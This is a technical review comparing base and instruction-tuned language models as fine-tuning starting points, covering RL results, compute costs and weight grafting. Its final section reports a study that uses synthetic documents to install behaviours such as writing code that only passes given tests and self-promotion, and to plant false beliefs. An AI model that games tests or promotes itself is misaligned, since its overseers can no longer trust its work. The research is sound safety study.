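| 7B | PPO | 43.1 | 38.5 |
| 7B | GRPO | 35.0 | 39.6 |
| 14B | PPO | 47.9 | 43.3 |

At 7B, the base model led the instruct model by 4.6 points with PPO and trailed it by 4.6 with GRPO. Switching algorithms changed the base model's score by 8.1 points, more than the gap between the base and instruct models in any row of the table. Group size also mattered. The table's GRPO scores, including the instruct model's 39.6, come from groups of five responses. When Jin and colleagues trained the 7B base model with a group size of one, it scored 41.0. They didn't report the instruct model at that size, so the comparison is incomplete, but a team whose base model is behind should probably try other settings before it changes checkpoints.

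The runs may also have differed in length. GRPO training sometimes collapsed after many steps, and Jin and colleagues then went back to the last stable checkpoint. If a model's training collapsed early, its score reflects less training, and the published averages don't show which models this affected.

At 3B, the better starting point depended on the kind of question, which the averages don't show. With both algorithms, the base model did better on all three sets of questions that usually need one fact, and the instruct model did better on all four that need several facts combined. On one of those four, Bamboogle, the base model scored 8.8 with PPO and the instruct model scored 26.4. Bamboogle has only 125 questions but counts as much in the average as any other set, and without it the 3B base model would have been very slightly ahead with PPO. The pattern is still consistent enough to suggest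 that a small base model has trouble learning to search more than once, so a team with multi-step questions should look at the results on those questions separately.

The same paper includes runs in which the models learned to reason without a search engine. In those runs, the base models finished 0.5 points ahead at both 3B and 7B and 1.8 points ahead at 14B, which is close to no difference.

Results on logic puzzles were similar. *Logic-RL* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. In a small example, Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight, and Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave, so Zoey must be a knave and Oliver a knight. The base and instruct models had nearly identical reward and accuracy curves, though the instruct model stayed slightly more accurate and the base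 model's responses lengthened faster.

Xie and colleagues used a reward that required the reasoning and the answer to appear between particular tags. They ended the prompt with the opening tag so that the model only had to continue from there, and they report that this made the format much easier for a base model to follow. Without the opening tag, the instruct model's early lead might have been larger. They then continued with a third checkpoint, a long-context version of the instruct model, so their headline result of 89 percent accuracy doesn't come from either of the models they had compared.

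They also tried Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version specialised in mathematics, but gave up on it because it kept writing Python code instead of reasoning in plain text, even after they penalised it for doing so. A specialised checkpoint can therefore have habits that get in the way, whether or not its maker separately instruction-tuned it.

Starting from an instruction-tuned model worked better in chess. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, trained models to choose the best move in chess puzzles, given the position and a list of legal moves. They mostly used base models, but in one extra experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, the instruct version did consistently better than the base version. They show this result only as a curve, and only for that pair of models.

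Another of their tests suggests what the advantage may be. They gave untrained models a position and two possible moves and asked which move was better.

| Model | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35.8% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.7% | 52.0% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 12.7% | 52.4% |

Choosing between the two moves at random would be right about 50 percent of the time. The instruct models did barely better than that, and the base models did worse, probably because they often gave no usable answer. In a second test, the models had to work out the position after a few moves, and all six scored zero. The instruct models seem to have been better at answering in the required form, but there is no sign that they knew more chess.

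### Why reinforcement learning can close the gap

In the code experiments, every base model scored below its instruction-tuned counterpart on HumanEval after SFT and preference tuning. In the search and logic experiments, the base models roughly caught up with the tuned ones and sometimes passed them. The strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model may partly explain this difference.

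By the exact solution given earlier, the ideal model multiplies the reference's odds for a better response by e^(Δr/β), where Δr is the difference in reward. Jin and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and set β to 0.001:

e^(1 / 0.001) = e^1000

If a base model is a thousand times less likely than the tuned model to give the correct answer, that handicap is a factor of only e^6.9, which is negligible compared with e^1000. With such a weak penalty, the ideal result hardly depends on the starting point. In the earlier DPO example, where β was 0.1, the factor was e^5 instead of e^1000, so a handicap of the same size decided the outcome.

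Real training doesn't reach the ideal, because a model learns only from the responses it happens to produce. This is where a tuned start helps. In GRPO, a question teaches the model something about correctness only if the group contains both right and wrong answers. If all five get the same reward, none of them is better than the average and there is nothing to reinforce. When each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of a mixed group of five is:

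1 − p^5 − (1 − p)^5

A model that succeeds 20 percent of the time gets useful feedback from about 67 percent of the questions, while one that succeeds 1 percent of the time gets it from about 5 percent. The stronger model therefore improves much faster at first. Its advantage shrinks as the weaker one starts to succeed, and near the end both may be learning from similar shares of the questions.

A base model also quickly learns much of what it lacks at the start. Over the first 100 of 500 training steps, the 7B base model in the search experiment wrote much shorter responses as it dropped filler text and adapted to the task. It began to search more often and improve substantially only after that. The instruct model had less of this to learn, which would explain why it led early and why the lead didn't last.

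The formula also explains how training can fail completely, because at p = 0 there are no mixed groups, however long training runs. When the chess models received a reward only for the single best move, two of the three base models learned almost nothing. Hwang and colleagues instead gave partial rewards based on a separate chess network's estimate of how likely each move was to win. These rewards distinguished better moves from worse ones even when every move in a group was wrong, and all three models improved.

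They still leveled off at 25 to 30 percent of puzzles solved, well below the 66.5 percent reported for chess programs at a strong club player's level. Training some of the models first on about 1,000 worked examples from OpenAI's o3 didn't raise this ceiling, and it made Llama worse. Hwang and colleagues conclude that the models' pretraining data contained too little about chess. They connect this to the claim in several other 2025 papers that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens abilities a model already has.

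Before training, the long-context instruct model solved 40 percent of logic puzzles with three people and 1 percent of those with eight. After training on puzzles with three to seven people, it solved 67 percent of the eight-person puzzles. A larger puzzle mostly needs more of the same steps, so this apparent counterexample may only mean that the model learned to apply those steps reliably for longer. In chess, no model could follow the pieces through a few moves, so training had much less to build on.

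A base model and its tuned version share the same pretraining, so if one lacks knowledge of the subject, switching to the other is unlikely to help. If the task instead requires a particular way of answering, the tuned model probably already answers that way, and the base model can learn to.

### New domains and languages

The usual way to add missing knowledge is continued pretraining, which trains the model on raw text from the new field or language. Hwang and colleagues mention ChessLLM, which learned from 20 billion tokens of complete games and reached a rating of 1788 without searching through future moves. They also warn that heavy training on chess notation can turn a model's ordinary replies into fragments of notation.

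That side effect is the main argument for doing continued pretraining on the base model and instruction tuning afterwards. Raw text contains few requests followed by helpful answers, so a tuned model that trains on it for long learns to continue documents again and may lose some of the habits its maker taught it. This is a real concern because a run the size of ChessLLM's would use more than 12 times as much text as all of OLMo-2-32B-Instruct's post-training.

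If instruction tuning comes last, the model already has the new knowledge when it learns to answer requests. A team working on a language can also write the instructions in that language, so the model trains on requests like those its users will type.

The drawback is that the team has to supply the instruction tuning itself. The Llama results above show how much can be missing when a team relies on public data, and they cover only English chat. A maker's post-training may also teach the model skills such as mathematical reasoning or tool use, and train it to refuse dangerous requests. A team that can't recreate these has a good reason to start from the tuned model and try to preserve them, for example by mixing general instructions into the new text. Starting from the tuned model is more attractive when there is little new text.

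The choice between a base and a tuned model may matter less at the largest scale. In *Intern-S1*, the Intern-S1 Team (2025) built a scientific model by continuing to pretrain Qwen3 models on 5 trillion tokens, more than half of them from scientific fields, and then applying reinforcement learning on over 1,000 kinds of task. The smaller of the two starting models was Qwen3-8B, which is the tuned version if the name is exact. The team didn't have to rely on the original tuning surviving intact, because so much new post-training followed. Few teams adding a language could afford training on this scale.

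*Intern-S1* also shows why a new domain can require more than new text. A tokenizer built mostly for ordinary language splits chemical formulas inefficiently, and it treats the letter C as the same token whether it stands for carbon, part of a DNA sequence or an option in a multiple-choice question. *Intern-S1* adds separate rules and representations for scientific notation, which fit up to 70 percent more characters into each token. Text in a new language can also be split inefficiently. If English averages four characters per token and the new language only 1.5, a prompt of the same length in tokens holds less than half as much text. Any tokens added to fix this start without useful meanings, and the model needs plenty of raw text to learn them, far more than a few thousand preference pairs provide.

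Before committing to any of this, a team would do well to check whether the knowledge is really missing. The chess study's tests are a good example to follow because they measured a basic skill that any competent player has. For a language, the team could have both versions translate simple sentences, with a few examples in the prompt to show the base model the format. If either version translates them well, the knowledge of the language is already there, and the model may only need training to answer in it.

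### One team, three tasks

Suppose a team has an open-weight model of about 8 billion parameters in both versions, and wants to use it for three separate projects.

The first task is to teach a house coding style with short functions, descriptive names and no long explanations. The team should start from the instruct model. It can write five solutions to each of a few thousand requests, and the developers can mark the best and worst for DPO. Because most of the solutions will be usable, the pairs will mainly show differences in style. Many of the base model's attempts might not answer the request at all, so the pairs would teach it to answer requests at least as much as to follow the style.

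Before training, the team should put its style guide in the instruct model's prompt and check how well the model follows it. If training is still worthwhile, the team must keep functional tests in the evaluation, since functional and quality scores can move in different directions. The base model is worth trying only if the instruct model still reverts to its developer's style after several attempts at tuning.

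The second project is answering questions from the company's documents, and the team has several thousand past questions with known answers. A program can check a model's answers against these, so the team can use reinforcement learning on either model. It first has each model attempt a few hundred questions five times and counts the questions that get both right and wrong answers. Suppose the instruct model gives mixed results on 60 percent of the questions and the base model on 10 percent. If the budget covers only a short run, the instruct model is the obvious choice.

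With a larger budget, the team should train both models until they stop improving. Stopping after 100 steps could underrate the base model, which may still be learning the format. The final comparison should use questions that neither model trained on and report results on multi-step questions separately. If the base model is behind, a run with another algorithm or group size would show whether the starting point is the cause.

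The third project is a customer-service assistant in a language with little text online. In a quick test, neither the base nor the instruction-tuned model can translate a simple complaint about a late delivery, and both mix in words from a neighbouring language. Preference tuning won't fix this. The team collects as much text in the language as it can and continues pretraining the base model on it, with some general text mixed in. It then runs SFT on requests and replies written by fluent speakers, followed by preference tuning for tone. The team also has to include examples of requests the assistant should refuse.

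If the test had gone better, the plan would be much shorter. A model that interprets the complaint correctly but replies stiffly or slips into English already has most of the knowledge the task requires. The team could then start from the instruct model and train it on a few thousand good replies, as it would to teach a house style.

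## Compute, time, data and access to base models

Of the 30 practitioners in Sivapiran and Uddin's survey, 22 said compute influences which model they start from, and 16 said time does. Preference training can take very little of either. Most of the extra compute and time needed to start from a base model goes to the stages before preference training, which the maker of an instruction-tuned model has already run.

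### What each route has to pay for

The table assumes that a team wants a general assistant that also follows the team's own preferences.

| Item | Starting from the base model | Starting from the instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| General instruction data | The team collects it or uses a public set | The maker has supplied it |
| General SFT | The team runs it | The maker has run it |
| Reasoning and tool use | The team trains them | The maker has often trained them |
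| Refusal of dangerous requests | The team trains it | The maker has usually trained it, but further tuning can weaken it |
| The team's preference data | The team collects it | The team collects it |
| Preference training | The team runs it | The team runs it |
| Evaluation | Every ability the assistant needs | The target task, plus a check for lost abilities |

The first four rows account for most of the difference, but they matter much less for a narrow job. A model that only sorts support tickets into categories doesn't need to hold a conversation or use tools, so the team can train a base model on sorted tickets, and the two routes then need about the same resources. The code experiment couldn't show a difference in resources because Sivapiran and Uddin ran the same number of training steps on both models.

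A base model may also contain some of what the first row lists. According to *Olmo 3*, the midtraining data for the Olmo 3 base models include instructions and worked reasoning to prepare the models for post-training.

### A small preference run

A common rule of thumb estimates the computation that training requires:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token, about 2 to process the token and about 4 to work out how to adjust the weights. A model with 8 billion parameters therefore needs about 48 billion operations per training token.

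Converting this to GPU time requires the training speed of each GPU. The Olmo team pretrained its 7-billion-parameter model at 7,700 tokens per second on each H100, a data-centre GPU from Nvidia. By the rule, that is about 3.2 × 10^14 operations per second.

Fine-tuning seems to run slower than pretraining. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, measured the GPU time for each stage of Olmo 3's training. Instruction SFT on about 1.7 billion tokens took 167 GPU-hours for the 7B model, but would have taken only 61 at the pretraining speed. A second pass through the data may explain part of the gap, since *WildTrace* (2026) reran this stage and went through the dataset twice. A speed of 1.2 × 10^14 operations per second per GPU matches the measured time, so it is a safer basis for an estimate than the pretraining speed.

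Suppose a team has 5,000 preference pairs and each response, together with its prompt, is 400 tokens long. That makes 4 million tokens. DPO also has to run each response through the reference model, which adds 2 operations per parameter and raises the multiplier from 6 to 8:

8 × (8 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^6) = 2.56 × 10^17 operations

(2.56 × 10^17) / (1.2 × 10^14) ≈ 2,100 seconds

The run takes about 36 minutes on one H100 and costs just over $1 at $2 per GPU-hour, the rate the Olmo team uses for its own estimate. It may take longer because DPO keeps the GPUs less busy than SFT does. In Olmo 3's training, the GPUs drew about half as much power during DPO. A two-hour run would still cost only $4.

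Preference data cost far more than training if people label them. At two minutes per pair, 5,000 pairs take 167 hours, or about $6,700 at $40 an hour. The team pays this whether it starts from a base or an instruction-tuned model. It should therefore spend a good part of its effort on choosing which pairs to label, since cheaper training would save almost nothing.

### A full pipeline

Olmo 3 is a good basis for estimating the rest of the base-model route because its developers released the data and code, and Morrison and colleagues published the cost of each stage. *Tulu 3* (2024) is an earlier open recipe, with data and code, for post-training Llama 3.1 base models.

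The table gives the GPU time for the final run of each stage of Olmo 3 7B Instruct. The last two columns scale it up by 8/7 for an 8-billion-parameter model and price it at $2 an hour.

| Stage | H100-hours, 7B (measured) | H100-hours, 8B (estimated) | Cost, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on worked reasoning | 2,409 | 2,750 | $5,500 |
| SFT on instructions | 167 | 190 | $380 |
| DPO | 225 | 260 | $520 |
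| Reinforcement learning | 3,777 | 4,320 | $8,640 |
| Total | 6,578 | 7,520 | $15,040 |

The whole pipeline would take about 39 days on a server with eight H100s. Running only instruction SFT and DPO would take 450 GPU-hours, or a little over two days on the same server, and cost $900. The reasoning stage improved the Instruct model's mathematics and code, so leaving it out would probably lower quality. *WildTrace* skipped this stage and ran instruction SFT directly on the base model.

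Reinforcement learning is the stage that uses the most compute because the model has to generate so many attempts. For the 7B Instruct model, generation took 3,305 of the 3,777 hours. In the smaller runs of *R3* (2025), a paper on training models to grade responses, SFT on 14,000 examples took about 8 H100-hours, while reinforcement learning on the same number took about 112 and improved results only modestly. Grading is a different task from writing responses, so the 14-fold difference is only a rough guide. In the search experiment, instruct models improved faster than base models early in reinforcement learning, so starting from an instruct model could shorten this stage when there is only enough compute for a short run.

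The $15,040 estimate is for a run in which every stage works the first time. Morrison and colleagues also counted the failed runs, hyperparameter searches and tests of different data during Olmo 3's development. With these included, the total GPU time across the model family was 14 times that of the final runs for SFT, 35 times for DPO and 12 times for reinforcement learning. Applying these ratios to the 7B Instruct model gives about 90,000 GPU-hours, or $180,000, which is roughly what it might cost to develop such a recipe. A team that copies an existing recipe should need far fewer attempts, though probably more than one per stage.

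Copying also means a team doesn't have to make the data itself. The Olmo team used about 4.9 million GPU-hours on a supercomputer with AMD chips to generate synthetic data for SFT and DPO and to remove reinforcement learning questions that were too easy. Each AMD unit does less work per hour than an H100, so the hours aren't comparable, but the total is clearly beyond most teams. The base-model route is feasible for a small team mainly because other developers have published their data.

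Compute costs don't include staff time, which published figures cover less well. In *Olmo 3*, experienced engineers using their own code took about nine days to post-train a 32B reasoning model on a cluster of 1,024 H100s. A full set of DPO runs at different learning rates needed only 18 hours, but took several days to complete because the cluster was unstable. Similar problems delayed reinforcement learning by at least another day.

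Suppose an engineer costs $3,000 a week. If reproducing the pipeline takes two months, the salary comes to about $26,000, well above the $15,040 for GPUs. A small preference run on an instruct model might take the same engineer a week, costing $3,000 in salary and a few dollars for the GPU. The two months and the week are guesses, but salary is likely to remain the larger cost in both cases. A team short of engineers therefore has more reason to start from an instruct model than a team short only of GPUs.

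### What SFT costs and adds before preference training

Feng and Pilanci (2026), in *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU*, compared SFT and DPO while testing COALA, a method that requires less computation. COALA freezes the language model and trains a small network on top of it to tell preferred responses from rejected ones. For the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models in the study, running SFT before DPO took 27 to 28 percent more computation than DPO alone. COALA took about 18 percent as much computation as DPO.

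Only the ratios between the compute figures are usable, because the absolute figures are too low. The figure for SFT on Llama-3.1-8B is 2,851 trillion operations, which by the rule above would cover about 59,000 tokens, or about two tokens for each of the dataset's 26,621 conversations. For DPO, Feng and Pilanci split each conversation into several preference pairs, 65,606 in total, so a team with one pair per prompt could find a different ratio between SFT and DPO.

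The table shows AlpacaEval 2 win rates, corrected for length, after SFT alone and after SFT followed by DPO. The three datasets are synthetic tutoring conversations, film reviews and general chat. Dolphin-7B is an instruction-tuned model derived from Mistral-7B.

| Model | Tutoring | Film reviews | General chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (base) | 6.8 → 24.2 | 8.4 → 24.3 | 6.2 → 17.7 |
| Dolphin-7B (tuned) | 17.4 → 34.7 | 16.2 → 33.9 | 14.9 → 26.4 |
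| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 10.9 → 40.7 | 8.2 → 21.8 | 7.4 → 18.9 |

Feng and Pilanci write that DPO without SFT often fails to beat a large model that has had only SFT. The win rates don't measure how many points SFT adds, because every DPO run in the table starts from an SFT model. But their conclusion agrees with the older LLaMA-1 experiment, in which DPO alone made the base model worse. A team starting from a base model has little reason to skip SFT, since it adds only about a quarter to the cost of DPO.

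The comparison between Mistral and Dolphin is more informative about the two routes. Dolphin led by 8 to 11 points after SFT and by 9 to 11 after DPO, so the extra preference training didn't close the gap. Dolphin's training used only slightly more computation, and its lead probably came from the tuning its makers had already done.

DPO did less well on a second benchmark, MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates replies out of ten. The Llama model scored lower after DPO than after SFT on two datasets and the same on the third. Mistral's score also fell on two of the three. Dolphin's rose on two and stayed the same on the other, which fits the earlier finding that DPO suits tuned models better. Feng and Pilanci averaged the scores over only 20 questions, so differences of a point may mean little.

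### Advice about the amount of data

Some makers of fine-tuning tools publish advice on which model to choose. Unsloth's *What Model Should I Use for Fine-tuning?* bases its recommendation on the number of training examples:

| Examples | Suggested starting point |
|---|---|
| More than 1,000 | Base model |
| 300 to 1,000, if the quality is high | Either |
| Fewer than 300 | Instruct model |

Unsloth cites no experiment for these thresholds, so they are advice from people who have seen many fine-tuning projects. On the same page, Unsloth also recommends starting with instruct models because they need less data and work with ordinary chat formats. Its *Fine-tuning LLMs Guide* repeats this and tells beginners to choose a small instruct model. A team with 2,000 examples could therefore end up with a different model depending on whether it followed the thresholds or the general recommendation.

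Unsloth's thresholds make some sense for a narrow task, such as its example of predicting whether a headline is good or bad news for a company. A thousand labelled headlines could well be enough to teach a base model to answer with one of two words, and the model wouldn't already tend to add an explanation. A general assistant has much more to learn. In the SimPO experiments, SFT on 200 times as many conversations as Unsloth's upper threshold still left Llama's base model far behind Meta's instruct model. A base model also trailed its instruct version on HumanEval after training on tens of thousands of code pairs.

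Neither experiment tested the thresholds directly. That would require training both versions of a model on, say, 100, 300, 1,000 and 10,000 rows from the same dataset, with several seeds at each size, to see where the base model catches up. That point would probably differ between tasks. The number of rows is also a crude measure, since one row can be a single label or a conversation of several thousand tokens.

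A team can run a small version of this test on its own data. With 2,000 examples, it can train both models on 500, 1,000 and then all 2,000. If the base model is behind but gaining on the instruct model at each step, collecting more examples may be worth it. If the gap stays the same, more examples of the same kind probably won't help. By the rule above, one pass through 2,000 examples of 400 tokens takes an 8-billion-parameter model about five minutes on an H100, so most of the work is in the evaluation. Unsloth also suggests trying both models when possible.

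Thinking Machines, an AI company that sells a hosted training service called Tinker, bases its advice on the purpose of the project instead. Its *Model Lineup* page recommends base models only for research or for teams that run the full post-training pipeline themselves, and already post-trained models for a particular task or domain. Its newer *Models & Pricing* page makes the same division. This advice also has no experiments behind it, but it fits the cost breakdown better than advice based on the number of examples. The main exception is a narrow task that needs little of the pipeline.

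### When there is no base model to choose

For some models, the makers release only the tuned version. *Olmo 3* notes that Qwen 3 32B has no released base version, although smaller Qwen 3 models do. A team planning to use the 32B model therefore has to start from the tuned version or switch to a size that has a base model.

Hosted services can also remove the choice. Tinker's older list had 22 models, including seven base models. The company retired all seven on 12 June 2026. The newer list has 26 models, and only two are base models, both from the Qwen3.5 family.

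| Qwen3.5 model on Tinker | Base version | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| 9B | Available | Available |
| 35B-A3B | Available | Retired |
| 4B | Not listed | Available |
| 397B-A17B | Not listed | Available |

A Tinker customer can compare base and instruction-tuned versions of the same model only at 9B. Training either version costs $1.463 per million tokens, so the price of compute doesn't favour either starting point. A project that takes months should also allow for checkpoints being retired, because if Tinker drops one halfway through, the team can't repeat its earlier runs on Tinker.

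Tinker offers several leading open-weight models of 2026 only in finished form, including GLM-5.3, Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Their makers may still have released the base weights, so a team interested in one of these models should look for a base checkpoint in the maker's own repository and check its licence.

A downloadable base version may not help much for the largest models. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters. At two bytes each, the weights take 5.6 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 70 H100s before training began. Compressed weights would need fewer GPUs, but most teams would still depend on a hosted service and on whichever version it offers.

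Fully open releases give a team more starting points. The Olmo team publishes checkpoints from the intermediate stages of training, so a team can start from an Olmo 3 model that has had instruction SFT but no preference tuning. *WildTrace* used this kind of checkpoint for its DPO run. A team that starts there doesn't have to run general SFT or work against preferences that someone else trained into the model. It still has to run preference tuning and any reinforcement learning it needs. For Olmo 3, reinforcement learning cost more than all the earlier post-training stages combined.

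## Training the base model and adding the change to the tuned one

A team with access to both the base and instruction-tuned versions of a model can train the base model, then add the resulting change in the weights to the instruction-tuned model. This technique is called grafting. Training the instruction-tuned model directly often damages the maker's tuning, and grafting avoids having to rebuild it afterwards. However, most of the evidence for grafting comes from training on documents, and there is much less for preference tuning.

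### The arithmetic

The base and tuned models usually have the same number of weights in the same arrangement, so a team can subtract one model's weights from the other's. The table shows this subtraction for an invented model with two weights.

| | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.00 | −0.50 |
| Instruct model | 1.10 | −0.52 |
| Post-training change (instruct − base) | +0.10 | −0.02 |
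| Base model after the team's training | 1.03 | −0.58 |
| New change (trained base − base) | +0.03 | −0.08 |

The team can take its trained base model and restore the maker's tuning by adding the post-training change:

1.03 + 0.10 = 1.13 and −0.58 − 0.02 = −0.60

It can also take the instruct model and add the new change:

1.10 + 0.03 = 1.13 and −0.52 − 0.08 = −0.60

Both give the same model, because the order of addition doesn't matter. With LoRA, the team can load the trained adapter onto the instruct model without subtracting anything, because the adapter is already a separate change.

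Grafting adds the two weight changes together and assumes that they don't interfere with each other, but their effects on the model's behaviour may not add up. Suppose the toy model's output is the product of its two weights. Post-training alone changes the output by −0.072 and the new training alone by −0.097. These sum to −0.169, but the grafted model's output changes by −0.178. The extra −0.009 comes from multiplying one change by the other, so it stays small as long as both changes are small.

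In real models, the post-training change does seem to be small. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Shadow-FT*, measured it as follows:

σ = Σ |W_base − W_instruct| / ( Σ |W_base| + Σ |W_instruct| )

For Llama-3.1-8B, σ averages 0.016. The denominator includes both models' weights, so the average difference between them is about 3 percent of the average weight. Everything the model learned in post-training is in that small difference, and a new change of similar size could disrupt it.

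### New languages and new facts

In *Chat Vector*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for a way to reuse the maker's tuning after continued pretraining on a new language. They trained the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model on 3.1 billion tokens, mostly in Traditional Chinese, then added the "chat vector", which is Llama 2's chat weights minus its base weights. In some runs, they did SFT on about 80,000 prompts with responses before adding the vector. GPT-4 scored the answers to 80 translated questions.

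| Starting model and training | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Base: Chinese text, then SFT | 6.13 |
| Chat: Chinese text, then SFT | 6.46 |
| Base: Chinese text, then chat vector | 7.03 |
| Base: Chinese text, SFT, then chat vector | 7.37 |

The chat vector alone worked better than Chinese SFT alone, and combining them worked best. The chat vector also restored safety behaviour. On prompts about insults, 66 percent of responses were unsafe after only Chinese-text training and SFT, compared with 7.5 percent after adding the chat vector and 13 percent after training the chat model directly.

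But a chat vector taken from English tuning can also make the model reply in English. When Huang and colleagues added the vector to another Chinese model, only 20.9 percent of its replies to safety prompts were in Chinese. Halving the vector raised this to 99.9 percent but cut the quality score from 7.07 to 4.61. When the model had already gone through Chinese SFT, adding half the vector gave a score of 7.89, and every reply was in Chinese. A team working on a new language therefore still has good reason to collect some instructions in that language.

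The post-training change can also carry over to a newer base model. In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues took the change from Llama 3.0 8B and added it to the Llama 3.1 8B base model. Accuracy on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, rose by 46.9 percent, and the resulting model beat Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

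Fleshman and Van Durme (2024), in *RE-Adapt*, used the same arithmetic to teach models new facts from unlabelled text. Since they couldn't control how the maker had trained the instruct model, they expected some interference and scaled both changes down:

final weights = base + α · new change + β · post-training change

Setting α and β to 1 gives an ordinary graft. Setting both to 0.5 worked well across models. Llama-3-8B learned from news articles published in 2020, then answered questions about that news and about unrelated topics without looking anything up.

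| Llama-3-8B | News: partial credit | News: exact match | Unrelated: partial credit | Unrelated: exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched instruct model | 33 | 19 | 46 | 34 |
| Instruct model trained directly | 38 | 22 | 39 | 22 |
| RE-Adapt | 46 | 27 | 52 | 34 |

The model learned some news from direct training but got worse at answering other questions. It learned more with RE-Adapt and avoided that damage, though its exact-match score on the other questions only stayed level. RE-Adapt's advantage on news was much smaller for the other two models, at two points of partial credit for Gemma and one for Mistral.

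### Turning instruction tuning down

Some of RE-Adapt's benefit may come from the scaling alone. Fleshman and Van Durme found that Llama-3 answered the unrelated questions better when they weakened its instruction tuning without training it on anything new. They call this partial adaptation:

weights = base + λ · (instruct − base)

Setting λ = 0 gives the base model, and λ = 1 gives the instruct model. For the toy model, λ = 0.5 gives weights of 1.05 and −0.51.

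İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving INSTRUCT Models for Free*, tried nine values of λ on 18 models. They tested each model on 21 sets of conventional language tasks, such as classifying text or extracting names, with a few examples in the prompt. Every model did best below full strength. The last column of the table shows the drawback, measured as the change in AlpacaEval 2 win rate from the instruct model to the best mixture.

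| Model | Base | Instruct | Best mixture | λ | Win rate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 64.8 | 60.9 | 65.9 | 0.25 | −16.6 |
| Llama-3 8B | 59.4 | 58.3 | 61.9 | 0.5 | −15.8 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 57.1 | 58.9 | 59.5 | 0.75 | −1.6 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 69.0 | 70.0 | 71.4 | 0.625 | −0.9 |

Llama-3 8B gained the most, scoring 2.5 points above the better of its two versions. The gains are probably slightly inflated, because İrsoy and colleagues chose the best λ on the same benchmark they reported results on. Lowering λ makes much more sense for a team that wants short labels than for one that wants a chat assistant. Larger models can often lose a little instruction tuning without a noticeable drop in win rate.

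*Soro* (2026), which built a Tajik chatbot, also mixed weights, and got the best results from a mix of about 80 percent its own instruction-tuned weights and 20 percent Google's Gemma 3 instruct weights. The right mix depends on how much a team has added and how much of the original model it needs to keep.

### Grafting ordinary fine-tuning

Wu and colleagues applied grafting to instruction data, which teams often use to fine-tune instruct models directly. They trained seven base models on 2,000 examples, added each resulting change to the matching instruct model at full strength, and compared average scores on mathematics, code and general knowledge. Qwen3-4B's instruct model averaged 68.0 without further training, 65.7 after direct training and 69.4 after grafting. Grafting had the highest average for all seven models, but its lead over direct training was only 0.2 points for Llama-3.1-8B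 and Qwen2.5-32B.

Ruan, Du and colleagues (2026) later got less favourable results in *GIFT*, where they trained on 2,000 mathematics examples and averaged accuracy over five benchmarks.

| Instruct model | Untouched | Direct SFT | Shadow-FT | RE-Adapt | GIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.8 | 8.9 | 18.0 | 10.3 | 22.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 16.5 | 8.4 | 16.7 | 7.4 | 19.5 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 16.8 | 12.2 | 17.4 | 14.1 | 19.7 |
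| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.3 | 21.2 | 38.0 | 37.5 | 42.9 |

Shadow-FT's plain graft did far better than direct SFT for every model, but the grafted Qwen model did worse than the untouched one. The same happened at all six sizes of Qwen2.5 tested, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. RE-Adapt did worse than the untouched model every time, perhaps because these problems depend on instruction tuning, which RE-Adapt halves.

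GIFT also trains the base model and grafts the change, but it multiplies each token's loss by q, the probability the instruct model gives that token:

L_GIFT = E [ Σ_t q_t · ( −log p(y_t | x, y_<t) ) ]

The base model therefore learns little from tokens to which the instruct model assigns low probability, many of which may reflect the style of the training data more than the mathematics. Using the instruct model's probabilities raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 38.0 to 42.9, while using the base model's own probabilities raised it to 41.0, roughly its original score. Most of the gain therefore came from reducing the influence of unlikely tokens, whichever model identified them.

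Ruan and colleagues used the same training settings for every method. This keeps the comparison simple, but the settings may not suit every method. Even so, adding the weight changes from training a base model to a strong instruct model can clearly interfere with the instruct model.

### Training on synthetic documents

*Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of side effects. It used synthetic document fine-tuning, in which researchers describe an alternative reality, generate news articles, company messages and reports set in it, and train a model to predict that text. Safety researchers use this method to give a model a belief or fault they want to study, and developers use it to teach a model values.

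Nutter and colleagues installed four behaviours, one at a time: concern for animal welfare, excessive optimism, writing code that passes only the given tests, and self-promotion. They trained one LoRA adapter directly on the instruct model and another on the base model, then added the second to the instruct model at full strength. The table shows averages over the four behaviours.

| Measure | Qwen3-14B: untouched | Direct | Grafted | Llama-3.3-70B: untouched | Direct | Grafted |
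|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installed belief | 25.1 | 95.1 | 98.1 | 38.5 | 94.8 | 97.8 |
| Real minus made-up | 87.4 | 31.4 | 69.7 | 78.0 | 22.6 | 66.1 |
| Consistency of preferences | 65.3 | 33.4 | 44.5 | 84.8 | 41.6 | 73.3 |
| Capability | 80.7 | 75.1 | 77.6 | 78.6 | 72.7 | 72.8 |
| Intended behaviour | 24.5 | 60.9 | 53.6 | 27.2 | 74.6 | 42.5 |

Installed belief is the average probability a model gives to the word "real" when asked whether something invented for the training documents is real or fictional. Both methods raised it above 94 percent.

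The second row uses the same kind of question about things the documents never mentioned. The score is the probability for real names minus the probability for made-up ones, so a lower score means the model is worse at telling them apart. Direct training lowered the score by about 55 points in both models, while grafting lowered it by 18 points in Qwen and 12 in Llama. Well-known fiction showed a similar effect. The untouched Qwen model gave Harry Potter a 1 percent chance of being real, which rose to 25 percent after grafting and 55 percent after direct training.

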